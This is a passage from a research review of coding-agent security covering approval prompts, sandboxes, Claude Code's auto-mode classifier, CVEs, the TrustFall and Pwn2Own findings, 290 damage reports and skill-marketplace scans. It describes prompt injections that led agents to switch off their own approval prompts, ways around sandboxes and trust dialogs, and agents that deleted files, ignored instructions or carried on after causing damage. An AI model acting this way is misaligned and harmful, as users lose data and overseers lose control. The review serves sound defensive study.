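The 76% for scope configuration is compatible with the Index's 30% for sandboxing because the two surveys use different definitions and samples. Wang and colleagues count almost any limit on what an agent can reach, including a list of forbidden commands, while the Index's figure covers only sandboxes and other forms of containment. Only five of the 17 products in Wang and colleagues' table of limits (Claude Code, Codex, Manus, Gemini CLI and ChatGPT) are among the 30 in the AI Agent Index.

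Products tend to combine defences. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each have written policies, approval prompts and configurable limits. Wang and colleagues write that mature products stack "three or four" categories of defence, but by their own count only three of the five appear in any product. Vendors also enforce limits at more than one layer. Claude Code uses both a list of blocked commands in the application and an operating-system sandbox, and OpenClaw uses both permission checks in its framework and containers.

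Approval prompts and sandboxes work well together. A sandbox lets harmless commands run without a prompt, and a prompt lets the user stop an action that a badly configured sandbox would allow. Both also tend to become more permissive with use. Claude Code saves each "always allow" choice, Copilot CLI accumulates grants over a session, and Gemini CLI offers to extend its permissions when it reaches a limit. Few products show users how much they have allowed in total. An entry such as "closed by default" may therefore be accurate for a user's first session but not for later ones.

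Wang and colleagues name only Cursor and OpenClaw as products that let anyone narrow the limits again, although they mention elsewhere that Claude Code users can do so by editing their settings. Claude Code has since begun to narrow some permissions temporarily in auto mode. When a user enters that mode, Claude Code suspends any permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, and restores it when the user leaves.

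The most prominent claim in Wang and colleagues' survey is that researchers and vendors work on different things. Their table contradicts their abstract, which describes intent anchoring and trust labelling as the categories "most heavily studied in academia". Policy specification has the most papers, with 13, while intent anchoring has five, the same number as runtime approval. The three categories that vendors use account for 22 of the 35 paper entries.

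There is better evidence for a mismatch between research and products within the categories. No paper on policies expects end users to write the rules, whereas Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot CLI all let them do so. Researchers mostly design formal languages that a program can enforce, while many vendors accept ordinary prose that only the model interprets. Wang and colleagues also cite a count of 41 research defences, of which 15 rely on a language model to judge the user's intent and nine or ten rely on explicit human participation. The research therefore leans towards automation, though it has not ignored people.

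### Testing the zero for intent checks

Much of the survey's argument depends on the zero it reports for intent anchoring. Wang and colleagues define this category as a mechanism that audits the agent's actions against the user's ordinary task description, earlier queries or past behaviour, without a separate security step for the user. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described something that may fit this definition.

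In December 2025, Google described a critic in its Chrome browser that checks an agent's actions against the user's goal. This fits the definition, because the user only has to state the task. Chrome is in none of the survey's tables, so the critic does not change the count of zero in 21. However, it casts doubt on the statement that the approaches researchers favour "remain undeployed", which covers the whole market. To refute that statement, a surveyor would also have to confirm that the critic was running in a released version of Chrome by April 2026, since vendors sometimes describe features before they ship them.

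Claude Code is in the sample. In March 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Developers had to enable it themselves. In August, Anthropic made it the default on most individual and team plans and stopped charging those customers for the tokens auto mode's classifier uses. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week.

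Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the mode reviews. Read-only actions, such as reading a file, run without review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. A classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the computer.

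The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes file contents, web pages and tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive through them. The review has two stages, and the first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the case and may clear it.

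The classifier applies more than 20 rules about what to block, such as destroying data or sending it outside the user's trusted systems. It then considers a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project, and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

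A separate check on Anthropic's servers scans incoming text for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning with an instruction for the agent to return to the user's request.

Under the survey's dimensions, auto mode would be coded much like TaskShield, the research prototype that Wang and colleagues place under intent anchoring. Both use a model to judge, one step at a time, whether an action fits the user's own words. If TaskShield belongs in that category, consistent coding would put auto mode there too.

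The survey requires only that a product have at least one mechanism that audits actions against the user's intent, and it sets no minimum for how many departures the mechanism must catch. Auto mode may meet this requirement, though a coder could object that it is mainly a check for danger. It starts from a list of harmful actions, so it would probably allow a harmless action unrelated to the task. It also often uses the user's words to allow an action. When Anthropic tried a version that was given only the tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

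The timing is less clear. A zero would be defensible based on the launch announcement alone, but it is harder to defend given the engineering post. The post probably describes the version from that spring, because the classifier it describes ran on Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models that the launch announcement lists as compatible with auto mode.

The sample also includes Codex, whose reviewer agent is a borderline case because it considers the user's authorisation only for requests that already need approval. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) reports that the reviewer was added to the code on 13 March, before the survey's cut-off, but users had to switch it on.

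Wang and colleagues write that no product has adopted risk-adaptive approval, in which the system interrupts the user only for riskier actions. But in their appendix they write that Codex approximates it, because Codex runs sandboxed commands freely and asks only when a command needs to cross the sandbox boundary. Codex comes closer still with the reviewer on, since a model then rates the risk of each request.

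| Mechanism | In the sample | Available by April 2026 | Fits the definition | Effect on the zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | No | Described in December 2025 | Yes | None on the count, but it weakens claims about the market |
| Auto mode as a preview | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it already had the intent rules | Count rises to 1 of 21 |
| Auto mode as a default | Yes | No | Yes | None on the April count, which is now out of date |
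| Codex's reviewer | Yes | Yes, as an option | Partly | Count rises by one on a broad reading |

Chrome was outside the sample, and the August default came after the original count, so neither makes that count wrong. The preview of auto mode and the Codex reviewer could, depending on the definitions used. The best estimate for April is that one or two of the 21 products, or 5% to 10%, had intent checks. Such checks were rare, as Wang and colleagues found, but probably not absent.

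According to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), OpenAI published its first page dedicated to the Codex CLI reviewer on 11 May. Until then, the details were scattered across changelog entries and source code comments, where careful readers could have missed them.

### Does adoption show that people are necessary?

Wang and colleagues call the 21 products a "natural experiment". They conclude from their counts that the vendors, working independently, converged on human participation as they gained experience because nothing else was as reliable.

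A natural experiment compares what happens to two groups when an event outside their control exposes only one of them. The survey is not a natural experiment because the vendors chose their own defences, possibly for reasons other than reliability. It also records no outcomes, such as how often attacks succeeded against products with and without approval prompts.

Copying is an alternative explanation. The 17 products in the survey's table of limits come from only 12 companies or projects, if GitHub counts as part of Microsoft. OpenAI has two products in the table, Google two, Microsoft three, and Cognition, which owns both Devin and Windsurf, two. Vendors can also read each other's manuals and build on the same free software. Claude Code and Codex both use Bubblewrap for their Linux sandboxes. The 21 products therefore clearly reflect fewer than 21 independent decisions. But no vendor has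 documented how much it borrowed from the others, so copying is plausible but not established.

Cost to the vendor is another possible explanation for the zero. An approval prompt needs little more than a dialog box, while an intent check needs a second model to review actions continuously. Anthropic warned at launch that auto mode might increase token use, cost and delays, and much of its design is meant to avoid running the classifier unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues reject cost as an explanation, but they consider only the burden on users, which is nil for an intent check, and not the vendor's expense.

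Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the zero count. Users may not value a safeguard they cannot see, and a refusal without an obvious trigger may annoy them more than a prompt would. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested either idea. Either one would keep intent checks out of products even if the checks worked well, so both are alternatives to the claim that vendors avoided the checks because they were unreliable.

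The choice of sample also matters, because the survey includes LangChain, CrewAI, Microsoft's Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit, which are frameworks for building agents. A framework can offer an approval function that few finished products turn on. More fundamentally, the survey covers only defences that involve a person, which partly predetermines its finding that people are involved. Wang and colleagues also write that all 21 products keep humans in the security loop, but they record no mechanism for Aider.

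In addition to the counts, they support their case by answering three objections. The first is that better models will soon make human involvement unnecessary. They reply that only the user knows some things, however capable the model is, and cite a study in which agents that could ask clarifying questions succeeded at up to 74% more tasks than agents that could not. This is a good argument for asking users what they want, but a weaker one for having them approve individual actions, because an automatic check could ask a question when the task is unclear and otherwise leave the user alone.

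They also reply that a model guarding another model can be fooled by the same attack, and that greater capability does not remove this weakness. The extent of the weakness depends on what the guard reads. Auto mode's classifier never sees the web page or file that misled the agent, although Anthropic concedes that an attack that takes over the agent may still get past the classifier. Codex's reviewer is more exposed because OpenAI gives it relevant tool outputs to read.

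The second objection is that people cannot keep up with the number of decisions. Wang and colleagues compare this with the security warnings in web browsers, which most users once ignored. Researchers simplified the wording, showed fewer warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and users then behaved more safely. The comparison supports both better-designed prompts and automation, because two of the three improvements took decisions away from users.

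The third objection is that this belongs to the study of user interfaces, not security research. The reply is that designers need to understand both attacks and human attention, which is reasonable but has no bearing on whether adoption proves necessity.

Later, in August, Anthropic replaced users' ordinary approval prompts with a classifier by default in one of the products the survey relies on most. If a vendor's choice shows what works, this change is evidence against the survey's thesis. Anthropic did publish outcome data with the change, including a study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Still, one vendor's decision is weak evidence about the whole field, whether it supports the thesis or contradicts it.

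### What documents cannot show

Closed products may have defences that no public document mentions. Vendors have some reason not to disclose them, since a detailed description of a filter also helps people who want to evade it. Anthropic's scan for planted instructions runs on its own servers, so a user inspecting the program on their computer would not find it. Surveyors know about it because Anthropic published a description of it. Failing to find such a description is only weak evidence that a defence does not exist, so the zeros reported by Wang and colleagues are less certain than their larger counts, which have good evidence from published descriptions.

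The terms used in the documents can also mislead. Barbaste and colleagues found that "sandbox" in the source code of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, refers to worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. Worktrees help keep sets of edits apart but don't stop a command from reaching the rest of the computer. Surveyors use the term loosely too. Staufer and colleagues write that HubSpot's Breeze agents have a "natural sandbox" because they mostly work with a company's internal databases. That may limit damage outside the company, but a hijacked agent could still alter or leak the records in those databases.

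Claims about testing have the same problem. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a survey coder can record that a test took place but not whether the agent did well.

Vendors also change how a defence works while keeping its name. After outside testers found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. It also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, however clearly the user asks. A survey that recorded "auto mode: yes" in April and again in August would show no change. In an August post, Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Codex's reviewer the week before, which might alter the results of a comparison run in July. Staufer and colleagues archived every web page they cited, so later readers can at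 least see what a vendor claimed at the time.

The most common mistake, even among careful surveyors, is to treat an undocumented feature as a missing one. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "None" from "None found" in their data, but one of their headline findings is that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI. They base this on 21 of 30 agents having no documented default disclosure. Some of those agents may well identify themselves in practice, but the team did not test this.

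Only one of the five Chinese agents has a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues point out that the others may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. Two native Chinese speakers checked for frameworks published only in Mandarin, which makes it less likely that any were missed because of language, but this check could not find internal policies.

Nine of the 30 agents have a documented sandbox or virtual machine, so the true share is at least 30% if the documents are accurate. It could be higher, but the published count does not show by how much, because it does not separate the other 21 into agents confirmed to have no sandbox and agents whose vendors have published nothing on the subject.

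## Code reviews, vulnerability records and incident reports

Vendors' documents describe how a defence should work. To find out where defences fail, researchers can inspect the products, read public records of known flaws, and collect users' accounts of damage. All three methods require someone to decide what counts as a failure, which is harder for agents than for most software because agents are supposed to run commands.

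### What NCC Group inspected

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper that the security firm NCC Group published in July 2026, covers coding agents that people run on their own machines. It describes Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they stood in May. Plaskett drew on vendors' manuals, earlier security advisories, Codex's open source code, and the sandbox rules that Claude Code and Cursor apply on a Mac. The paper leaves out MCP servers, other plugins and cloud versions, and focuses on flaws that let an attacker run commands, not on data theft.

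All three products combined permissions with a sandbox, but relied on each to different degrees. Claude Code relied mainly on permissions, applying the user's deny rules first, then the rules that require a prompt, then the allow rules. Its optional sandbox covered only shell commands and the programs they started.

Cursor's desktop version ran its sandbox by default on a Mac. The agent could write files and run commands inside the project folder without asking the user, but it asked before reaching outside the folder or contacting a website that was not on a default list of trusted hosts. Plaskett notes that anyone can upload material to some of those hosts, such as GitHub, so an attacker could use them to send instructions to the agent and extract data. Codex has one setting for what the agent can technically do and another for when it must ask the user.

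Security protections also differed between versions of the same product. Cursor's command-line version prompts the user to decide whether to trust a new folder, while the desktop version leaves that check off by default. Anthropic's desktop app runs its general-purpose agent, Cowork, in a virtual machine, but the app's coding tab appears to share its code with the command-line version of Claude Code, which has no such isolation.

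Reading the code also shows how much work a vendor has put into a defence. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) counted the default rules that six harnesses use to filter shell commands: about 150 in Claude Code, 122 in Visual Studio Code's Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI, 10 in OpenCode and none in Cursor. A product with more rules is not necessarily safer, because such rules only match the text of a command.

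### Intended behaviour or vulnerability

Plaskett found it hard at first to tell which attacks vendors would accept as vulnerabilities and which they would call intended behaviour. In the paper, the distinction depends mostly on whether the user has already trusted the project. It is a vulnerability if a project's code runs before the user accepts the trust dialog, but if the user accepts a project whose settings launch a script, vendors consider the result the user's responsibility.

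After that point, an attack still counts if it escapes the sandbox, avoids a required prompt or overwrites files the harness should protect. Damage in a mode that skips all permission checks does not count, because vendors document the danger. Persuading the model to attempt something harmful is not enough either. In limited tests, Plaskett found that models often refused obviously malicious requests but accepted similar ones that looked routine. The paper therefore treats the model as unreliable and requires the harness to contain whatever it attempts.

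Plaskett's tables list 29 known flaws that fall on the vulnerability side of this line.

| Flaw class | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs before the user trusts the project | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandbox escape | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Action avoids a required prompt | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Protected settings overwritten | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Connection to an unapproved host | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe handling of links that open the agent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
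| Total | 17 | 10 | 2 |

Claude Code has the most entries, and more than half of them concern prompts for the user's approval. A vendor can keep its vulnerability count down by promising users less protection. Claude Code runs certain commands without asking because they are supposed to be read-only, so if one of them can also write a file, that breaks the vendor's promise to the user. Cursor's desktop version lets commands write inside the project without a prompt, so the same behaviour there breaks no promise, although the sandbox still limits the damage. Likewise, a product that never asks the user for trust cannot have a vulnerability in which code runs before trust is given.

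### What a public record contains

A flaw that a vendor accepts as a vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security staff use to track flaws and fixes. The record normally gives the affected versions, a description and a severity score from 0 to 10. Three examples for coding agents show how much a surveyor can learn from such records.

| Record | Product and affected versions | Flaw class | Severity | Date |
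|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 | GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio 2022, version 17.14 before 17.14.12 | Command injection | 7.8 | August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code before 1.0.111 | Project code runs before trust | 8.7 | October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code before 2.0.65 | Project settings redirect traffic before trust | 5.3 | January 2026 |

The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm could follow, not how many people ran the affected version. The first score uses an older version of the scale than the other two, so the gap between 7.8 and 8.7 means little.

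In the Copilot case, planted text could lead the agent to change its own settings so that it stopped asking for approval. Microsoft fixed this in version 17.14.12. The two Claude Code flaws took effect at startup, when Claude Code acted on some of a project's settings before the user had answered the trust dialog. One flaw let the project run code, and the other could send Claude Code's traffic, including the user's access key, to an attacker.

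Anthropic fixed the first by making MCP servers wait for the dialog and the second by ignoring the setting when it came from a project. Similar flaws kept appearing, including CVE-2026-33068 in March 2026, in which a project setting made Claude Code skip the trust dialog. Plaskett describes another, present until version 2.1.90, in which Claude Code on Windows could start a program planted in a repository before the user had trusted that repository. Cursor's command-line version also had such a flaw, and Rashidi's survey collects several of these cases. The common cause is that project settings come from whoever wrote the project, so each setting that a harness reads before the user trusts the project needs its own check.

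### TrustFall and the meaning of consent

In May 2026, the security company Adversa AI published *TrustFall*, in which Utevsky tested four command-line agents on a project that defined its own MCP server and approved that server in its own settings. All four agents preselected "yes" when asking the user to accept the folder, and started the server as soon as the user accepted, without any action by the model. The server ran outside any sandbox with the user's full permissions. The agents differed only in the information they gave the user beforehand.

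| Agent | Dialog warns about MCP servers | Dialog lists the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic reviewed the TrustFall report and declined it as outside its threat model. In its view, a user who trusts a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration. CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the trust dialog, whereas in TrustFall the code runs afterwards.

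Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there but argues that users do not know what they are accepting. According to the dialog, Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can reach files anywhere in the user's account. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning that the project's MCP configuration could run code, and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off.

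Utevsky also describes Claude Code's warnings as inconsistent. If a project tries to switch off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with refusal preselected, but it shows no second warning when a project approves its own MCP servers. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of protection.

Anthropic's rule is clear, and a vendor cannot protect people who knowingly run a stranger's program. But the rule depends on somebody seeing the dialog. Companies also run Claude Code in automated build systems, where no dialog appears, and Utevsky showed that a project's MCP server could start there without anyone's consent. The recommended precaution is to keep unreviewed code out of such systems.

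Utevsky checked the other three agents after receiving Anthropic's answer. Because all four behaved alike, Utevsky treated the problem as a shared convention rather than a bug to disclose to each vendor, so *TrustFall* includes only Anthropic's response. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, the security company Mindgard makes a related complaint that approving a folder once also approves every later change to its files, whoever makes it. Mindgard reported this to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026, and all three closed the report as not a bug. Google labelled it intended behaviour.

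TrustFall would count as zero in a survey of accepted vulnerabilities, but as four in a survey of products in which a downloaded project can start its own program after one keypress. Both counts would be correct, so surveys need to state their counting rules for readers to interpret the results.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a hacking contest in which researchers win money for demonstrating working attacks on widely used products. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about vulnerabilities and passes it to vendors, runs the contest. Pwn2Own's Berlin event in May 2026 had a separate category for coding agents for the first time.

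*Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) summarises the rules for that category. The attack had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and had to arise in a common use of the agent. The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary, flaws that worked only in unsafe or permission-less modes, and misleading displays that did not concern permission prompts. These exclusions are close to where Plaskett draws the line, and the organisers kept them for their October contest in Ireland.

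Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, reported four agent attempts on the first day. The second day's results included four more, and the third day's included three. A successful attack that relies on an already reported flaw is called a "collision" and usually earns less.

| Product | Attempts | Worked with new flaws | Worked, but a collision | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
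| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The contest paid a total of $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws in agents, browsers, operating systems, servers and other targets. The prizes for the 11 agent attempts add up to $205,000.

Codex had the most new flaws with three, followed by Cursor with two and Claude Code with none, which is the reverse of the order in Plaskett's tables. The zero for Claude Code is misleading because all three attacks on it worked, using flaws that someone else had already found. Such collisions matter to the organisers, who do not want to pay twice for the same flaw, but the earlier discovery does not make users safer if their agent still has the flaw.

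Results also depended partly on luck, because the organisers drew the order of attempts at random. Two teams that used the same flaw would have received different results depending on who went first. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) makes this point about the attacks on Anthropic's products. Two of those attacks reused flaws from earlier in the contest.

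The contest is good evidence that skilled researchers could break into all three vendors' agents without relying on a permission-less mode. Trend Micro traces the problems to similar causes in each agent: older developer tools with more abilities than an agent can safely use, and prompts that ask users to accept risks they cannot judge. Plaskett also found that a flaw in one agent often turned up in another because the vendors had made similar design choices. Codex was hacked again on the first day of the October contest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) describes the cause as a single argument-injection bug, a flaw in how a program passes options to a command.

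### What 290 reports of damage show

The contest rules exclude cases where the agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved and cases where the user has switched the prompts off. Both are common, and user reports cover them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused files or were shown to be able to. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and only 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28).

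The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to develop their labels. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

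A report could have several causes, so the following counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Model took a wrong action | 130 |
| Model did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Model followed planted instructions | 21 |
| Harness's guardrails failed | 147 |
| Harness's policy was too rigid for the task | 130 |
| User had approved everything in advance | 80 |
| Prompt did not tell the user enough | 31 |

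Prompt injection contributed to only 7% of the reports, although NVIDIA's testers call it the primary threat to coding agents. It could still be a major threat, because most accidental deletions are obvious to the victim, while a successful theft of credentials may go unnoticed. But the figure shows that vulnerability records, which mainly concern attackers, omit most of the damage that users describe.

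In the most common guardrail failure, with 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so an agent blocked from reading a file with those tools could still read it through the shell. In 52 reports, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect. Another 41 involved sandboxes that were too strict for ordinary work, such as running tests, or that left valuable files exposed inside the boundary.

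Zhong and colleagues conclude that current products give users two poor options. If the agent asks about everything, users face hundreds of prompts in a session, many of which show a command but not what it will do to their files. If users turn the prompts off, nothing stops a mistake. Strict limits can push people towards the second option. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

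The 80 reports with blanket approval fit this account, but they cannot show how much riskier blanket approval is. They make up 28% of the reports, which would suggest no added risk if 28% of all sessions also ran without prompts, but a much higher risk if only 5% did. Nobody knows the real share of sessions for these 13 harnesses.

The researchers also built a file system called YoloFS. It holds an agent's changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it undo mistakes. It asks the user in advance only about sensitive access, because reading a secret can't be undone. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%)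 and needed less input from the user. These are the developers' own tests, and YoloFS covers only files, so an agent could still do damage through an outside account. Still, they show that there is an alternative to full access and constant prompts.

### Automated review of agent code

Automated code review is meant to find flaws before they cause incidents, by analysing a program's code without running it. General-purpose scanners do this for ordinary software, but they may not detect that a function is a tool a language model can call with text from a stranger. Agent Audit, a 2026 research tool designed for agent applications, traces data through the code to dangerous operations and checks for exposed credentials and excessive permissions. AgentLens, from November 2026, also reviews open agent code automatically.

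In its developers' test, Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 planted or annotated flaws in 22 code samples and raised 6 false alarms. Its recall was therefore 95%, and 87% of its 46 alarms were correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of harmless items.

With only 42 flaws, a standard 95% interval for the recall runs from about 84% to 99%, and it would be wider if flaws in the same sample resemble each other. The test also covers only known flaws, so a tool could find nearly all of them and still miss a class of flaw that nobody had thought to include.

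False alarms would matter more in ordinary code, where flaws are rarer. The tool raised six false alarms in 22 samples, or 0.27 per sample. If it scanned 1,000 similar samples containing 20 flaws, at the same rates it would find 19 of them and raise about 273 false alarms, so only 6.5% of its alarms would be correct. A survey that counted every alarm as a vulnerability would report about 292 vulnerabilities instead of 20.

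This kind of review mostly excludes closed products, because the tools need source code. Researchers can read all of Codex's harness, including each change to it. For Claude Code, they have to work from the program that Anthropic ships to users. That program provides some information, and Plaskett reproduces a fragment of the code behind the Windows flaw. But it is slower to analyse than source code, and it omits whatever runs on Anthropic's servers. A lack of findings for a closed product may only mean that the reviewers could not examine its code.

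### Why vulnerability counts do not rank products

The number of published flaws depends on more than the number of flaws in the product:

published flaws = flaws present × share that researchers find × share that becomes public

Suppose product A has 20 flaws, researchers find 80% of them, and the vendor publishes all 16 that they find. Product B has 50 flaws, but researchers find only 20% of them and the vendor publishes half of those, so its record has 5 entries. B has less than a third as many entries as A, even though it has two and a half times as many flaws.

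Researchers find a larger share of the vulnerabilities in a popular product because more people use and study it. Trend Micro describes Claude Code as immensely popular with users and a very popular target at the contest. A popular product also has more accidents, so comparing the 97 reports about Claude Code with the 28 about Copilot in Zhong and colleagues' collection requires knowing how much people used each one.

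Bounties also influence which products researchers examine. In Berlin, the first successful attack on Codex earned $40,000 and the first on Cursor $30,000. The organisers received more entries than they could accept, so they chose among them, and other teams withdrew. They limited the October contest to researchers who had already earned at least $15,000 from the programme, plus up to ten newcomers (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). A product may have few successful attacks because few were attempted. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*, a French news report on the October contest, gives the same warning about the phones there.

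Public source code makes flaws easier to find and fixes easier to notice, while a vendor's disclosure policy determines how many flaws are recorded. Almost all of Plaskett's entries for Claude Code and Cursor link to security advisories, but both entries for Codex link to changes in its source code. A surveyor who searched only for advisories would have missed both Codex entries, and outsiders might never have known about the same fixes in a closed product if they weren't announced. The 17 entries for Claude Code therefore partly reflect Anthropic's willingness to publish advisories.

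Comparing one product's counts over time is also risky, because researchers now find flaws faster. Infosecurity Magazine cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures for all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. An agent's count might have doubled over those months without the agent becoming less secure.

Vulnerability records are more useful for comparing how vendors respond to flaws than for counting the flaws in their products. A surveyor can check how long each vendor took to fix a reported flaw, whether it told users, and whether the same type of flaw came back. These findings still depend on what the vendor accepts as a flaw, but they depend much less than flaw counts do on how many people searched for flaws.

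## Scanning plugin marketplaces

In 2023, researchers could still review plugins for language models by hand. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner did this for ChatGPT plugins, which let OpenAI's chatbot use outside services. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the review covered hundreds of plugins. It raised privacy and safety concerns because third parties wrote the plugins and ChatGPT relied on the plugins' written descriptions.

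Skills and MCP servers have the same two problems, but there are now too many to read. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub alone grew from about 33,400 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. Researchers therefore scan plugins automatically and check a small sample by hand.

### From crawl to hand-checked sample

A large scan usually has four stages: collecting the plugins, removing duplicates, analysing the rest, and manually checking some of the results. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scan, run in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code added skills.

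Liu and colleagues' crawler collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. It could not retrieve 7,353 of them (17%) because their repositories no longer existed. Malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear because platforms and users remove the ones they notice, so Liu and colleagues warn that their results may understate the problem. A crawl can also be impossible to repeat. ClawHub's public archive of skill files went offline between Xiong and Zhang's March and June crawls.

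Liu and colleagues then removed exact copies, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and skills not written in English, which left 31,132. Removing copies can change a count considerably. For example, about a fifth of the 296,389 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded from three marketplaces and GitHub were duplicates.

Near-copies are harder to handle when counting malicious skills. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets containing 8,414 records of malicious skills. Only 7,539 had distinct text, and these fell into 4,588 families with similar structure. Any of the three numbers could be reported as the total.

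Liu and colleagues built SkillScan, which combines fixed rules with language-model classifiers. It searches for 14 patterns in four groups: prompt injection, data theft, excessive privileges, and risks from outside code. It found at least one of them in 26.1% of the skills.

To check SkillScan, the researchers compared its results with 200 skills that people had labelled. The human coders agreed well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.83. SkillScan caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct. If those 200 skills resemble the rest, these rates can be used to correct the headline figure:

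26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 = 27.4%

SkillScan's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so it seems to apply its definition of "vulnerable" fairly well, but that definition is very broad.

### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberately harmful code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and risky patterns that may do no harm. They acknowledge that SkillScan cannot reliably tell these apart. A skill can count as vulnerable because it installs the newest version of a library instead of a specific version. Skills for security testing had the highest vulnerability rate, 67.4%, partly because such tools are supposed to contain code that looks like an attack.

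They also report that skills with scripts are "2.12× more likely" to be vulnerable than skills without them. This is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. If 25% of skills without scripts were vulnerable, an odds ratio of 2.12 would mean that 41% of skills with scripts were vulnerable, about 1.7 times the rate.

Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 1,899 MCP servers that found general software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and, counted separately, tool poisoning (malicious tool descriptions) in 5.5%. That study used different definitions, so its lower figures are not evidence that MCP servers are safer than skills. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites another study, of 10,240 MCP servers, which found that about 13% could perform undocumented high-risk operations.

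*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the labels by the skill author's intent. It calls a skill "risky" if its purpose is legitimate but it could cause harm, which covers much of what other researchers call vulnerable.

| Label | Author's intent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable or risky | Legitimate | Careless code that an attacker could exploit |
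| Suspicious | Unclear | Hidden instructions with no explanation |
| Malicious | To compromise the user | Instructions to steal passwords |

Marketplaces do not all use "suspicious" and "malicious" in the same way. On ClawHub, "suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku televisions that received this label. A known OpenClaw maintainer had written it, but it accepted commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. ClawHub labelled another skill "malicious" because it openly promoted ways for automated browsers to avoid detection, though the person installing it would not necessarily be the victim.

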